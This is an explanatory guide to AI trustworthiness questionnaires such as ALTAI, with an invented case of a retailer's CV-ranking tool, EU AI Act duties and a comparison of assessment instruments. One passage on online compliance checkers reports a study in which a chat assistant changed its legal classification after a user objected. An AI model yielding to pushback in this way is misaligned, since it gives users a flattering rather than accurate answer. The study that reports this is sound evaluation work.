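# Structured questionnaires for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems

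## What a trustworthiness questionnaire is and what it is for

A trustworthiness questionnaire is a structured set of questions for judging whether people can justifiably rely on an AI system for a particular job. Companies fill one in before they deploy a system, auditors use them to examine other people's systems, and researchers use them to study AI systems or study the questionnaires themselves. A widely used example is the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), published in July 2020 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up.

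An invented case shows how the parts fit together. A retail chain in the European Union hires about 400 people a year and receives about 20,000 applications, or 50 for each post. It has bought a tool that reads each application, scores it from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants for each post by score. The vendor trained the tool on past hiring decisions at other companies. The chain's 20 recruiters plan to read the top ten applications for each post, and to read further only if none of those is suitable. If they never read further, no person will read 16,000 of the 20,000 applications.

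### From requirements to an overall opinion

The questionnaire has three levels. The top level consists of requirements, the few broad properties that a trustworthy system should have, such as transparency, fairness or human oversight. "Is the ranking tool under human oversight?" is too broad to answer directly, because it covers whether recruiters understand the scores, whether they may overrule them, and whether they ever do. Each requirement is therefore divided into sub-questions narrow enough to answer with evidence about one system in one use. One sub-question in ALTAI is whether the people who oversee the system have been trained in how to exercise that oversight. For the employer, this becomes whether the twenty recruiters have been trained in when and how to overrule the ranking.

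The third level is evidence, which can be any document, test result, observation or testimony that supports an answer. Here it might be the attendance list from the vendor's training session, with 14 of the 20 recruiters on it, and the session's slides, which explain the scores at length but don't mention overruling them.

An evaluator is anyone who answers the sub-questions or judges the answers of others. Along with each answer, the evaluator writes a rationale, which explains how the evidence led to that answer. An example is "Fourteen of twenty recruiters attended, but the session did not cover overruling, so the training is incomplete." "Training took place" is a weak rationale, because a reader could not tell from it why the answer was yes, no or something in between.

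From the answers, the evaluator can report the results for each requirement separately, in a requirement profile, and then form an overall opinion. This opinion is a reasoned conclusion about the whole system in its intended use, with its limits stated. The evaluator cannot reach it by adding up the answers. For example, the ranking tool could do well on dozens of sub-questions about security and record-keeping and still be unfit for use because it ranks older applicants lower for no good reason.

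ALTAI supplies the requirements and the sub-questions. The evaluator has to find the evidence and reach the opinion.

### Trustworthiness and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* begins by distinguishing trust, an attitude that one party has towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of that other party. Either can exist without the other. For example, a recruiter may trust a ranking tool because its top candidates interview well, even though the tool pushes down everyone with a gap in their work history. Psychologists measure trust with scales, such as the twelve-item one that *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested on 1,485 people. Users rate statements like "the system is dependable".

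A high score on such a scale is not necessarily good. Scharowski and colleagues describe how people misuse a system they trust too much and leave a useful system unused when they trust it too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) therefore treats appropriate reliance, rather than trust, as the goal. Judging whether the recruiters' trust is appropriate requires knowing how well the tool ranks. A trustworthiness questionnaire is meant to establish this by means other than asking the recruiters how they feel.

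Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, where the trusted party really is trustworthy, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A questionnaire can only improve the justification, and justified trust can still be misplaced. For example, a careful evaluator with good evidence may reasonably approve a tool that later turns out to discriminate.

Trust also usually involves a task as well as two parties, because one person trusts another *to do something*. It might be reasonable to rely on the ranking tool to sort applications for shelf-stacking jobs but not at all to choose shop managers, so an assessment has to cover one system in one use.

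Some philosophers would object to calling any machine trustworthy. Annette Baier argued that a person who trusts can be betrayed, while a person who merely relies on something can only be disappointed, because we expect goodwill from those we trust. On this view, a ranking tool, like an alarm clock, has no goodwill and so can be reliable but not trustworthy. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) finds that the European guidelines assume the contrary, that AI systems can themselves be objects of trust, and calls this assumption "non-trivial".

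An assessment doesn't depend much on who is right. "Trustworthy" can mean that relying on the system for the stated use is justified, and an evaluator can establish that without assuming that software has motives. The vendor and the employer do have motives, though, and several of the European requirements concern such organisations' conduct as much as the software's behaviour.

### How ALTAI came about

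The European Commission created its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry. The group's history appears in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the web version of ALTAI. In December 2018 the group published draft ethics guidelines, which drew more than 500 comments, and it presented the finished text on 8 April 2019. It held that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it set seven requirements. Their meaning, in short, following the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and the later list, is this:

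- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and someone can supervise the system, overrule it or choose not to use it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system works accurately and reliably, withstands attack and has a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after the quality of its data and controls who has access to them.
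- Transparency: people can trace how a result came about, get an explanation that suits them, and know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system does not put groups at an unfair disadvantage, people with disabilities can use it, and those it affects have a say.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on work, society, democracy and the environment, including effects on future generations.
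- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

*Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) starts from the same four principles as the expert group (respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and prevention of harm) but arrives at six requirements instead of seven. It treats societal and environmental well-being as underpinning the rest, and it groups security with privacy, whereas the expert group put it with robustness. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about the ranking tool could therefore report different results for privacy, because only one of them counted a weakness against hackers under that requirement.

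The 2019 guidelines already contained an assessment list, which the Commission piloted from 26 June to 1 December that year. Participants could fill in a technical or non-technical online survey, or send comments and examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The expert group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

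Their feedback exposed weaknesses in the list's feasibility, content and structure, and in how it related to existing rules. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. All of these changes make a list easier to use. Surveys and interviews of this kind are a good way to learn whether organisations can work with a set of questions, but not whether systems that do well on the questions later behave well.

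The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020, as a document and an interactive web tool. In the document, the group offers "an initial approach for the evaluation of Trustworthy AI" and hopes that the questions will encourage "thoughtful reflection to provoke appropriate action". It designed the list for self-assessment by the organisation that builds or uses a system, not for external assessment. Organisations may leave out elements that are irrelevant to their system and add others that suit their sector.

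In a disclaimer near the front, the group's members say they "do not offer any guarantee as to the compliance of an AI system" with the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for damage that results from relying on the list. A vendor who tells the retail chain that its tool "passed ALTAI" is therefore claiming more than the group was willing to promise. Since organisations can drop elements from the list, the chain would also need to know which ones the vendor kept.

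A completed list also does not settle the employer's legal position. Software that sorts CVs for recruitment counts as high-risk under the EU's main law on AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines, but ALTAI remains voluntary.

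### Five uses and how much each demands

People use trustworthiness questionnaires when improving a system's design, buying a system, approving one internally, auditing one from outside, or appraising one in research. How strong a conclusion they need depends on the use.

A developer who wants to improve a design only needs a questionnaire to show what to work on next. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes how the team behind AgeX, a program that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays, scored its own system with ALTAI. Human agency and oversight scored lowest, at 3.66, followed by societal and environmental well-being at 3.75. The team added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy, though this gave nobody more control over the program. It also decided that the five requirements with higher scores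 called for no changes. The scores are good enough for choosing what to work on next, but they would be weak evidence that the other five requirements were met, because the developers were assessing their own system.

Buyers need a firmer conclusion, because the seller holds much of the evidence and has an incentive to present it favourably. The conclusion must help them choose between products or decide which conditions to put in the contract. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) tried ALTAI on a bought system, an off-the-shelf product recommender.

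With internal approval, someone in the organisation decides whether the system may go live and is accountable for that decision. Auditors have terms for how far that person can rely on a report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from "limited assurance", a lower level that some standards permit, for instance when the auditor has had only limited access to evidence. The paper also distinguishes a safeguard's design from its operation. A written rule that recruiters may overrule the ranking is part of the design, but only a record of what recruiters do with the ranking can show whether the rule operates in practice. Someone who approves the tool because of the rule alone does so without that evidence.

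An external audit usually needs the strongest evidence because it has to satisfy people who will never see that evidence, such as customers, regulators or rejected applicants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. The level expresses how confident the auditor is, not how good the company's safeguards are, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that they are very poor. Missing evidence can determine the result too. Under the scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), auditors give one of four ratings to each stage of a system's life and to the system overall. The lowest rating means that they did not get enough access to judge, and if one stage receives it, so does the whole system, however well the other stages are rated.

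An appraisal done for research can leave more uncertainty about the system, because it doesn't have to lead to deployment. To learn whether ALTAI suits purchased systems, Tokas and colleagues had three researchers and the company that provided the case complete it independently. Finding that it suited such systems badly would have been as useful to them as finding that it suited them well. The answers about the system in such a study can be tentative, as long as other researchers can follow how they were reached.

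The retail chain has already signed its contract, so it mainly faces an internal approval decision, though it can still return the ranking tool within 90 days. Before then, its head of recruitment must decide whether to let the tool rank live applications as planned, use it under conditions (such as having recruiters also read a random sample from below tenth place) or return it. The chain will do a self-assessment because it is responsible for what happens to 20,000 applicants a year, but it did not build the tool, and the vendor holds the training data and most of the test results. The head of recruitment needs a conclusion about these posts, these applicants and these twenty recruiters, with enough evidence that she could defend it to the applicant ranked eleventh. She does not need proof that the tool would be fair at every company that might buy it.

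## Choosing a questionnaire and setting the scope

The head of recruitment has 90 days and can choose from dozens of published questionnaires. Most cover similar properties. They differ more in who answers, what kind of answer they allow and what the evaluator has at the end.

Six examples show the range of available tools. ALTAI is the European expert group's list for self-assessment. Canada's Treasury Board publishes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete before they automate administrative decisions. AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines a checklist with software that tests the model. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published its assessment catalogue in 2021. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has offered an AI Risk Management Framework since 2023, together with a playbook of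 suggested actions. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for reviewers who appraise healthcare prediction models.

| Instrument | Purpose | Who answers | Groups and questions | Form of answer | Evidence demanded | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Reflect on one system and improve it | The organisation that builds or uses it | 7 requirements; over 100 questions, counting follow-ups | Yes or no, choices from a list, ratings of one's own measures | No attachments required | Diagram of results by requirement, with recommendations |
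| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Determine how much is at stake in an automated decision | The federal department responsible | Two sets, on risk and on mitigation; about 100 questions | Mostly multiple choice, with points | Little beyond the answers, which the department publishes | Impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Check a system against governance principles | The company that builds or uses it | 11 principles; process checks for all, technical tests for 3 | Yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation; test results | Documents, plus the model and test data | Report without a pass mark |
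| Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue | Structured examination of one system | Developers document, assessors judge | 6 dimensions, divided into risk areas; the number of questions depends on the risk | Written argument against stated targets | Documentation and test results | Judgement for each dimension, then for the whole |
| NIST framework and playbook | Manage AI risks across an organisation | The organisation, in any sector | 4 functions, 19 categories, 72 subcategories | None prescribed | The organisation decides; the playbook suggests documents | No score or verdict |
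| PROBAST+AI | Appraise a study of a clinical prediction model | Reviewers of the study | 4 domains; 16 questions on development, 18 on evaluation | Yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information | The published study and its supplements | Low, high or unclear concern |

The number of questions is a poor guide to the work involved, since an evaluator may answer one question in a minute and need a month of testing for the next. The 72 subcategories in NIST's framework describe outcomes an organisation should achieve, so someone has to turn them into questions about a particular system before the framework can be used as a questionnaire.

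Evaluators can also combine instruments. They might take extra questions from the Responsible AI Question Bank, use the Z-Inspection process to organise the work of an interdisciplinary team, or score the published studies of a clinical system with APPRAISE-AI.

### Three contrasting designs

Canada's questionnaire adds up answers about risk, such as how hard a decision would be to reverse, to give a raw impact score. Answers about safeguards add up to a separate mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the raw impact score falls by 15%. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If a department scored 58% for a tool like the retail chain's, the tool would be at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough safeguards, the score would drop to 49.3%, which is Level II, where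 the department may automate the decision fully. One advantage of this method is that departments that give the same answers always get the same level. But the level reflects only how much harm a bad decision could do, so a department can complete the questionnaire without finding out whether its system ranks people well.

The Fraunhofer catalogue relies on argument instead. For each of six dimensions (fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection), the assessor first estimates how much damage a failure could cause. If the potential damage is small, a short justification is enough. Otherwise the developer sets targets, preferably measurable ones, and documents what it has done to meet them in the data, the model, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. The assessor then judges whether the measures meet the targets and weighs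 conflicts between dimensions, such as a fairness test that requires more personal data. The resulting conclusion is much better supported than a points total if the assessor can see all the evidence, but the retail chain can't because the vendor holds much of it.

MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* is for organisations that use AI under EU law. For most questions, the evaluator picks a risk level from 1 to 10, and these levels feed into an overall indicator. But 14 of the possible answers suspend the questionnaire, for example that nobody has analysed the input data for bias, or that staff have had no training for the system. Good scores on other questions therefore cannot compensate for a missing bias analysis. The weakness is how freely evaluators can score the answers that let them continue. If they answer that there was a bias analysis, for example, they may choose any risk level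 from 1 to 10, so two evaluators with the same report could choose very different levels.

The retail chain chooses ALTAI because it is doing a self-assessment and can adapt the list to its own case. It also follows Fraunhofer's practice of setting a target before looking at the evidence, so that it is less tempted to accept whatever the vendor's test report shows.

### What EU law requires

The preamble of the EU's AI Act includes ALTAI's seven requirements, but only as non-binding principles. The binding requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. No article is devoted to fairness, but the one on data governance requires the provider (here the vendor) to look for biases in its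 data and correct them. None of these articles deals specifically with societal and environmental well-being, so the chain goes further than they require if it answers ALTAI's questions about the tool's effects on recruiters' jobs.

The chain is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor how the system works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate duty to support the AI literacy of staff has applied since February 2025. Lawmakers softened it in July 2026, so employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The fact that six recruiters missed the vendor's training therefore doesn't alone put the chain in breach of the literacy duty, but it would be harder to reconcile with the oversight duty.

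That oversight duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, as the National Law Review notes.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

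There is also an exception for high-risk systems already on the market before their date: the Act's high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the vendor first put that type and model on the market, even if a customer buys a copy later. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The ranking tool is already on sale, so the high-risk rules may never apply to it if the vendor doesn't change its design significantly. The chain would therefore be unwise to postpone its assessment on the assumption that the law will force the vendor to do the work by the end of 2027. Equality and data protection law already protect the applicants.

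The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest thing to a trustworthiness questionnaire required by law. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out the assessment for most high-risk uses, as must any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants would therefore have to carry one out, but a retail chain using the same tool would not.

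Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to develop a questionnaire template for this assessment. As of early December 2026, only a draft exists. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 16 November 2026 as the draft's publication date and 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and is looking for deployers to try it on their own systems. Once the template is final, organisations required to do the assessment will have to use it and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. They may refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

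Those who want to start sooner can choose among several unofficial or national guides, which have different weaknesses. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer organisation, finds that the Dutch method, FRAIA, encourages reflection across disciplines but needs a facilitator to keep discussion from becoming superficial. CECU also credits the Council of Europe's HUDERIA with an explicit option to stop a project. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and mainly addresses public authorities. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is for EU-funded researchers and carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method for these researchers rates likelihood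 and severity on four levels for each right and never averages across rights.

### Online compliance checkers

A company that finds this confusing may turn to a free online compliance checker. The user typically answers some questions about a system, and the checker returns the system's probable risk class under the AI Act, often with a list of duties. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026 to one checker run by a non-profit organisation.

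The researchers found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were publicly accessible, reasonably popular and up to date with the Act's official text. Eight of these were questionnaires, two were chat assistants and two were technical tools that analyse documentation or test results. The researchers then wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose AI model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each scenario into all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

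Tao and colleagues' study shows how disagreements between checkers arise, but it gives no agreement rate, and no error rate because the researchers did not establish a legally correct answer for every output. One checker classified any system with "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited. Another included a question about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to what the Act bans. A company whose door lock recognises faces could get opposite results from the two. One of the chat assistants classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. The researchers also show a conversation in which a checker changed its classification after the user objected.

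Users could inspect the logic of the two technical tools, which are open source, and of the non-profit's questionnaire, because the non-profit discloses it. Other questionnaires left it unclear why an answer led to a particular branch. None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from them.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge (a word such as "may" or "likely"). For CV screening the figure was 49%, but it ranged from 20% with one checker to 80% with another. Some hedging is right, because the law often depends on facts that the checker doesn't have. A useful report would identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. The researchers found that the reports often failed to do this.

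The retail chain would gain little from a checker. It already knows that recruitment software is high-risk, and the checkers are best at classification. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, where an assessor needs evidence about data, oversight and accuracy. The chain would also have to make sure that a checker distinguished the chain's duties from the vendor's. Only four of the eight questionnaires identified the user's role in their reports, and the CV-screening scenario tested them from the vendor's side. Tao and colleagues recommend using the checkers for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance. That advice seems right, though slightly too favorable to the chat assistants.

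### Setting the scope

Before answering any sub-questions, the evaluator has to decide what the answers will be about. Five decisions settle most of this, and making them in order helps because each narrows the next.

The assessment of the ranking tool should cover four components: the program that extracts jobs and qualifications from each application, the model that calculates the score, the screen that shows recruiters the ranking, and the chain's own rule that recruiters read the top ten. If the program misreads an unusual CV layout, a good applicant gets a low score even with a perfect model. If the chain raised the limit from ten to fifteen, the number of applications that might go unread would fall from 16,000 to 14,000 a year without any change to the software. The careers website and the interviews are outside the scope because the tool plays no part in them.

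**Which use?** The chain will use the tool for about 400 shop-floor and warehouse posts a year. It fills managers' posts by promotion, without the tool, so the assessment does not cover them. The tool can also send automatic rejections to everyone below a chosen score. The scope should record that the chain will keep this function switched off, because switching it on would create a different use with much less human oversight. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* recommends describing a system's intended purpose precisely enough to test. "Ranks applications for entry-level retail jobs so that a recruiter can decide which to read" meets that standard, but "Helps retailers hire better" is too vague.

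**Which people does it affect?** Article 27 does not bind the chain, but its list of required contents is useful here. An assessment under it must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect in the specific context, and the specific risks of harm to them. The obvious group is the 20,000 applicants, especially those ranked eleventh or lower. The system also affects the twenty recruiters, because it changes their work and they may get the blame for its mistakes. The evaluator decides to compare applicants' results by age, sex, disability, ethnic origin and gaps in work history, which are common among people who have cared for children or relatives.

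The chain can work out age and employment gaps from most applications, but it holds no data on ethnic origin and little on disability. The 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require such checks. If the chain decides against collecting the data, it should state in the scope that the assessment cannot detect discrimination by ethnic origin, so that nobody later mistakes the lack of findings for a good result.

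**Which stage of the life cycle?** The chain has bought the tool but has not used it on live applications. The evaluator can examine the vendor's documents and run the tool on last year's applications, but cannot yet observe how recruiters use its rankings, so some answers can only be about plans. MediaLaws provides separate questionnaires for before and after deployment. Before deployment, the evaluator answers whether the organisation *has planned* to test the system's performance, and afterwards whether it *has tested* it. The evaluator fills in the later questionnaire from scratch instead of updating the old answers, which makes it less likely that plans will be mistaken for completed work. The chain schedules a second assessment for six months after launch, when the tool will have ranked about 10,000 applications.

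**Which version?** The vendor has delivered version 4.2 and expects to update it every three months. The chain needs to decide whether evidence about another copy of the tool applies to this one. For example, the vendor's test report might concern version 4.0 with a bank's settings. The chain also needs to decide how much the tool can change before the chain's own assessment is no longer valid.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* illustrates the second problem with the example of a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the vendor retrains it every night for a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the vendor insists that it is the same system, but many of the doctors disagree. The paper proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements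 and the level at which it meets them. Taken literally, this test is very strict, since almost any retraining shifts accuracy a little. The test becomes workable if the organisation decides in advance how much change it will tolerate.

The chain does this with past applications. It sets aside the 1,000 applications for 20 earlier posts and records the 200 that version 4.2 places in a top ten. After each update, it has the tool rank the same applications again. If more than 10 of the 200 fall out of the top ten, the evaluator reopens the sub-questions on accuracy and fairness. Even if fewer fall out, they could come mostly from one group, so the evaluator also checks whose applications they are. Whatever the test shows, the evaluator reopens the assessment if the chain uses the tool for a new type of job, changes the limit from ten, or starts rejecting applicants automatically. From December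 2027, the evaluator should also ask the vendor whether an update counts as a significant change of design, because such a change would bring the tool under the high-risk rules.

The scope is then short enough to write at the top of the questionnaire: "This assessment covers version 4.2 of the ranking tool with automatic rejections off. Twenty recruiters will use it, reading the top ten of about 50 applications for each shop-floor or warehouse post. We assessed it before launch, using the vendor's documents and a trial on last year's applications." A vendor's certificate that covers version 4.0 at a bank is still worth reading, but the evaluator now has to explain why it applies to this version and use.

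## Breaking a requirement into sub-questions

Once the evaluator has written down the scope, they need questions that somebody at the chain or the vendor can answer. ALTAI provides a first draft. Its seven requirements have 19 subsections and 69 main questions, many with follow-ups. Technical robustness and safety has 21 main questions and transparency has only five, though a rejected applicant might well care more about transparency.

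### A branch on over-reliance

Under human agency and oversight, one main question is whether the system could affect human autonomy by leading users to over-rely on it. The follow-up is whether the organisation has procedures to avoid this.

For the ranking tool, the answer to the main question is yes. A busy recruiter with 50 applications and a ready-made top ten has little reason to doubt the order. She might invite an applicant from the top ten who lacks the forklift licence that the job requires, or never see an excellent applicant ranked fourteenth. The evaluator should write down both possibilities, because the procedures are hard to judge without knowing what they are supposed to prevent.

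The chain has a written rule on overruling and the vendor's incomplete training, so the evaluator could truthfully answer that procedures exist, and the branch ends there. The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not add a question about whether users actually over-rely on the system.

The chain therefore adds a sub-question about how often recruiters follow the ranking when it is wrong. It can get a first answer before launch by holding a rehearsal. Each of the twenty recruiters receives a ranked list of past applications for a warehouse post, with one unlicensed applicant in the top ten. If 13 of them invite that applicant to an interview, the procedures are failing. The figure in daily use could be higher, since people tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching.

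### Risk, process and results

The chain's longer branch now has three kinds of question. A risk question is about what could go wrong. A process question is about what the organisation has done, and in ALTAI it often begins "Did you put in place". A results question is about what somebody found by looking or measuring.

ALTAI consists largely of process questions. Its subsection on unfair bias has 15 questions, counting follow-ups, and 14 of them are about something the organisation did or considered. The other is whether the organisation's definition of fairness is commonly used. One follow-up is whether the organisation ensured "a quantitative analysis or metrics" to test that definition, but the organisation does not have to report the results.

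A system can therefore do well on such a list even if it does its job badly. Suppose the vendor has a written strategy against bias, trains its developers to recognise it, uses a public testing toolkit and gives customers an address for complaints. It can truthfully answer yes to many of the questions. Suppose also that a fifth of the chain's 20,000 applicants are over 50. The vendor could give the same answers even if the tool placed 12% of these applicants in a top ten, compared with 22% of everyone else.

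Process questions are still worth including, although their answers aren't enough on their own. Before launch, the most important results often don't exist yet. A good result can also be out of date after the next update if nobody is responsible for repeating the test. And a general list can hardly specify the right result for both a dental program and a ranking tool, but both need someone to check for bias.

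### An exercise with an invented supplier

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian. SMIRK was still in development, so they invented a supplier, Company X, that was building it for a carmaker. Two of the eight researchers drafted the answers, two refined them with ethics in mind, and the other four checked them from an industrial perspective.

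On over-reliance, they answered that the driver must know whether SMIRK is operating in the conditions it was designed for. A dashboard light could show this, but the carmaker would have to decide whether to add one. Similarly, the vendor can display a warning beside a doubtful score, but only the retail chain can require its recruiters to act on the warning.

The researchers considered 18 of the 69 main questions inapplicable. These included all eight on society and the environment, which they thought too broad for a supplier of one component, and four on accessibility, which they left to the carmaker. That is reasonable from the supplier's point of view, but nobody will address accessibility if the carmaker assumes the supplier has done so. An evaluator should write down who has to answer each such question instead of marking it "not applicable". Applicability also depended on the version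 of SMIRK. The first version raised no privacy concerns because it learned only from synthetic images, but later ones would learn from footage of real streets.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI. Their exercise also illustrates, probably unintentionally, how little is needed to answer a process question. The researchers invented Company X and gave it fairness training for all employees, a data protection officer and a toolkit for detecting bias. They could then answer most of the list without reporting how many pedestrians SMIRK missed.

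They made three recommendations for the next version of ALTAI:

- There should be variants for different stages of a system's life, such as concept, development and operation, because many of the questions seem to presuppose a complete product.
- Groups of engineers and ethicists should adapt the list to particular industries, starting with examples from each.
- The expert group should reorganise the list by splitting up the long requirement on robustness and safety, removing overlaps and numbering every question.

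The overlaps are easy to find. For example, one main question in the subsection on unfair bias is whether the organisation considered the diversity and representativeness of users and subjects in the data. One of its follow-ups repeats this question with "where relevant" added at the start.

### Fitting the list to a stage and a sector

Later work partly follows the first two recommendations. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, used ALTAI before deployment on three kinds of system: an assistant that suggests how to relieve overloaded power lines, a system that reschedules trains after a disruption, and one that plans how to divide airspace among controllers. The grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal, which manages air traffic, helped define the scenarios. *Application of the ALTAI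 tool to power grids, railway network and air traffic management* contains the operators' answers.

The assessment concentrated on technical robustness and safety. Mussi and colleagues concluded that such systems must withstand cyberattacks and disrupted data, leave final decisions under human supervision, and let operators return to manual control. These specifications for future systems are useful to a designer, but they don't show that any of the three systems would meet them.

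In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) turn ALTAI's questions into design requirements. For example, the question about procedures to prevent over-reliance could become a requirement that the screen show a train dispatcher several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, instead of a single recommendation. They add that ALTAI needs further specialisation for critical systems.

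*Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems* (2025) adapts ALTAI to the design of a railway management system and offers a simple way to tailor the list. It sorts ethical concerns into those within the current scope, those relevant at a later stage and those not relevant. The second group is the most valuable, because without it an evaluator would have to guess at an answer or drop the question for good.

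The retail chain sorts ALTAI's 69 main questions in the same way. It will answer 41 now and 17 after launch, including whether it regularly surveys recruiters about their understanding of the scores. It drops the other 11, including whether the system simulates social interaction. Dropping awkward questions is the easiest way to improve a result, so the evaluator writes a reason beside each of the 11 and keeps them in the file. If the chain later adds the vendor's chatbot for applicants, the evaluator restores the question about social interaction.

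### The Responsible AI Question Bank

Another approach is to collect far more questions than any one evaluator needs and let each evaluator select from them. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe such a collection they built at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks and chose five that were internationally known, contained questions and came from different regions or a leading company. The five were ALTAI, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, NIST's framework, one from the government of New South Wales and Microsoft's impact assessment.

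The researchers extracted 382 questions and merged those on similar topics, which left 293. After a first round of trials, they revised the collection again. They also added ten questions to cover the EU's AI Act and 22 to cover ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. The 2024 version has 245 questions in 26 categories, under eight principles from Australia's AI ethics framework. Accountability has 57 questions, partly because of these additions, while contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, has four. These totals depend on what the source documents contained, so an evaluator who selected questions in proportion to them would ask very few about rejected applicants' right to object.

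Each principle has one broad question, with sub-questions on three levels below it. Level 1 is for executives and senior managers, level 2 for managers and team members with specific roles, and level 3 for the people who do the technical work. Links between the levels let an evaluator start with a general concern and follow it down to a technical detail. In one example, the level 1 question is whether all users can understand the outcome. The level 2 question is whether the team designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and the level 3 question is whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

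Lee and colleagues suggest that answers at the lower levels together give a crude measure of the answer to the question above. In this example the measure would be very crude, because the level 1 question is about a result and the two below it are about process. A vendor could choose the simplest possible model and still show recruiters a score that none of them understands. The links help an evaluator decide what to look at next, but she should answer the top question from direct evidence, such as by having recruiters explain a few scores in their own words.

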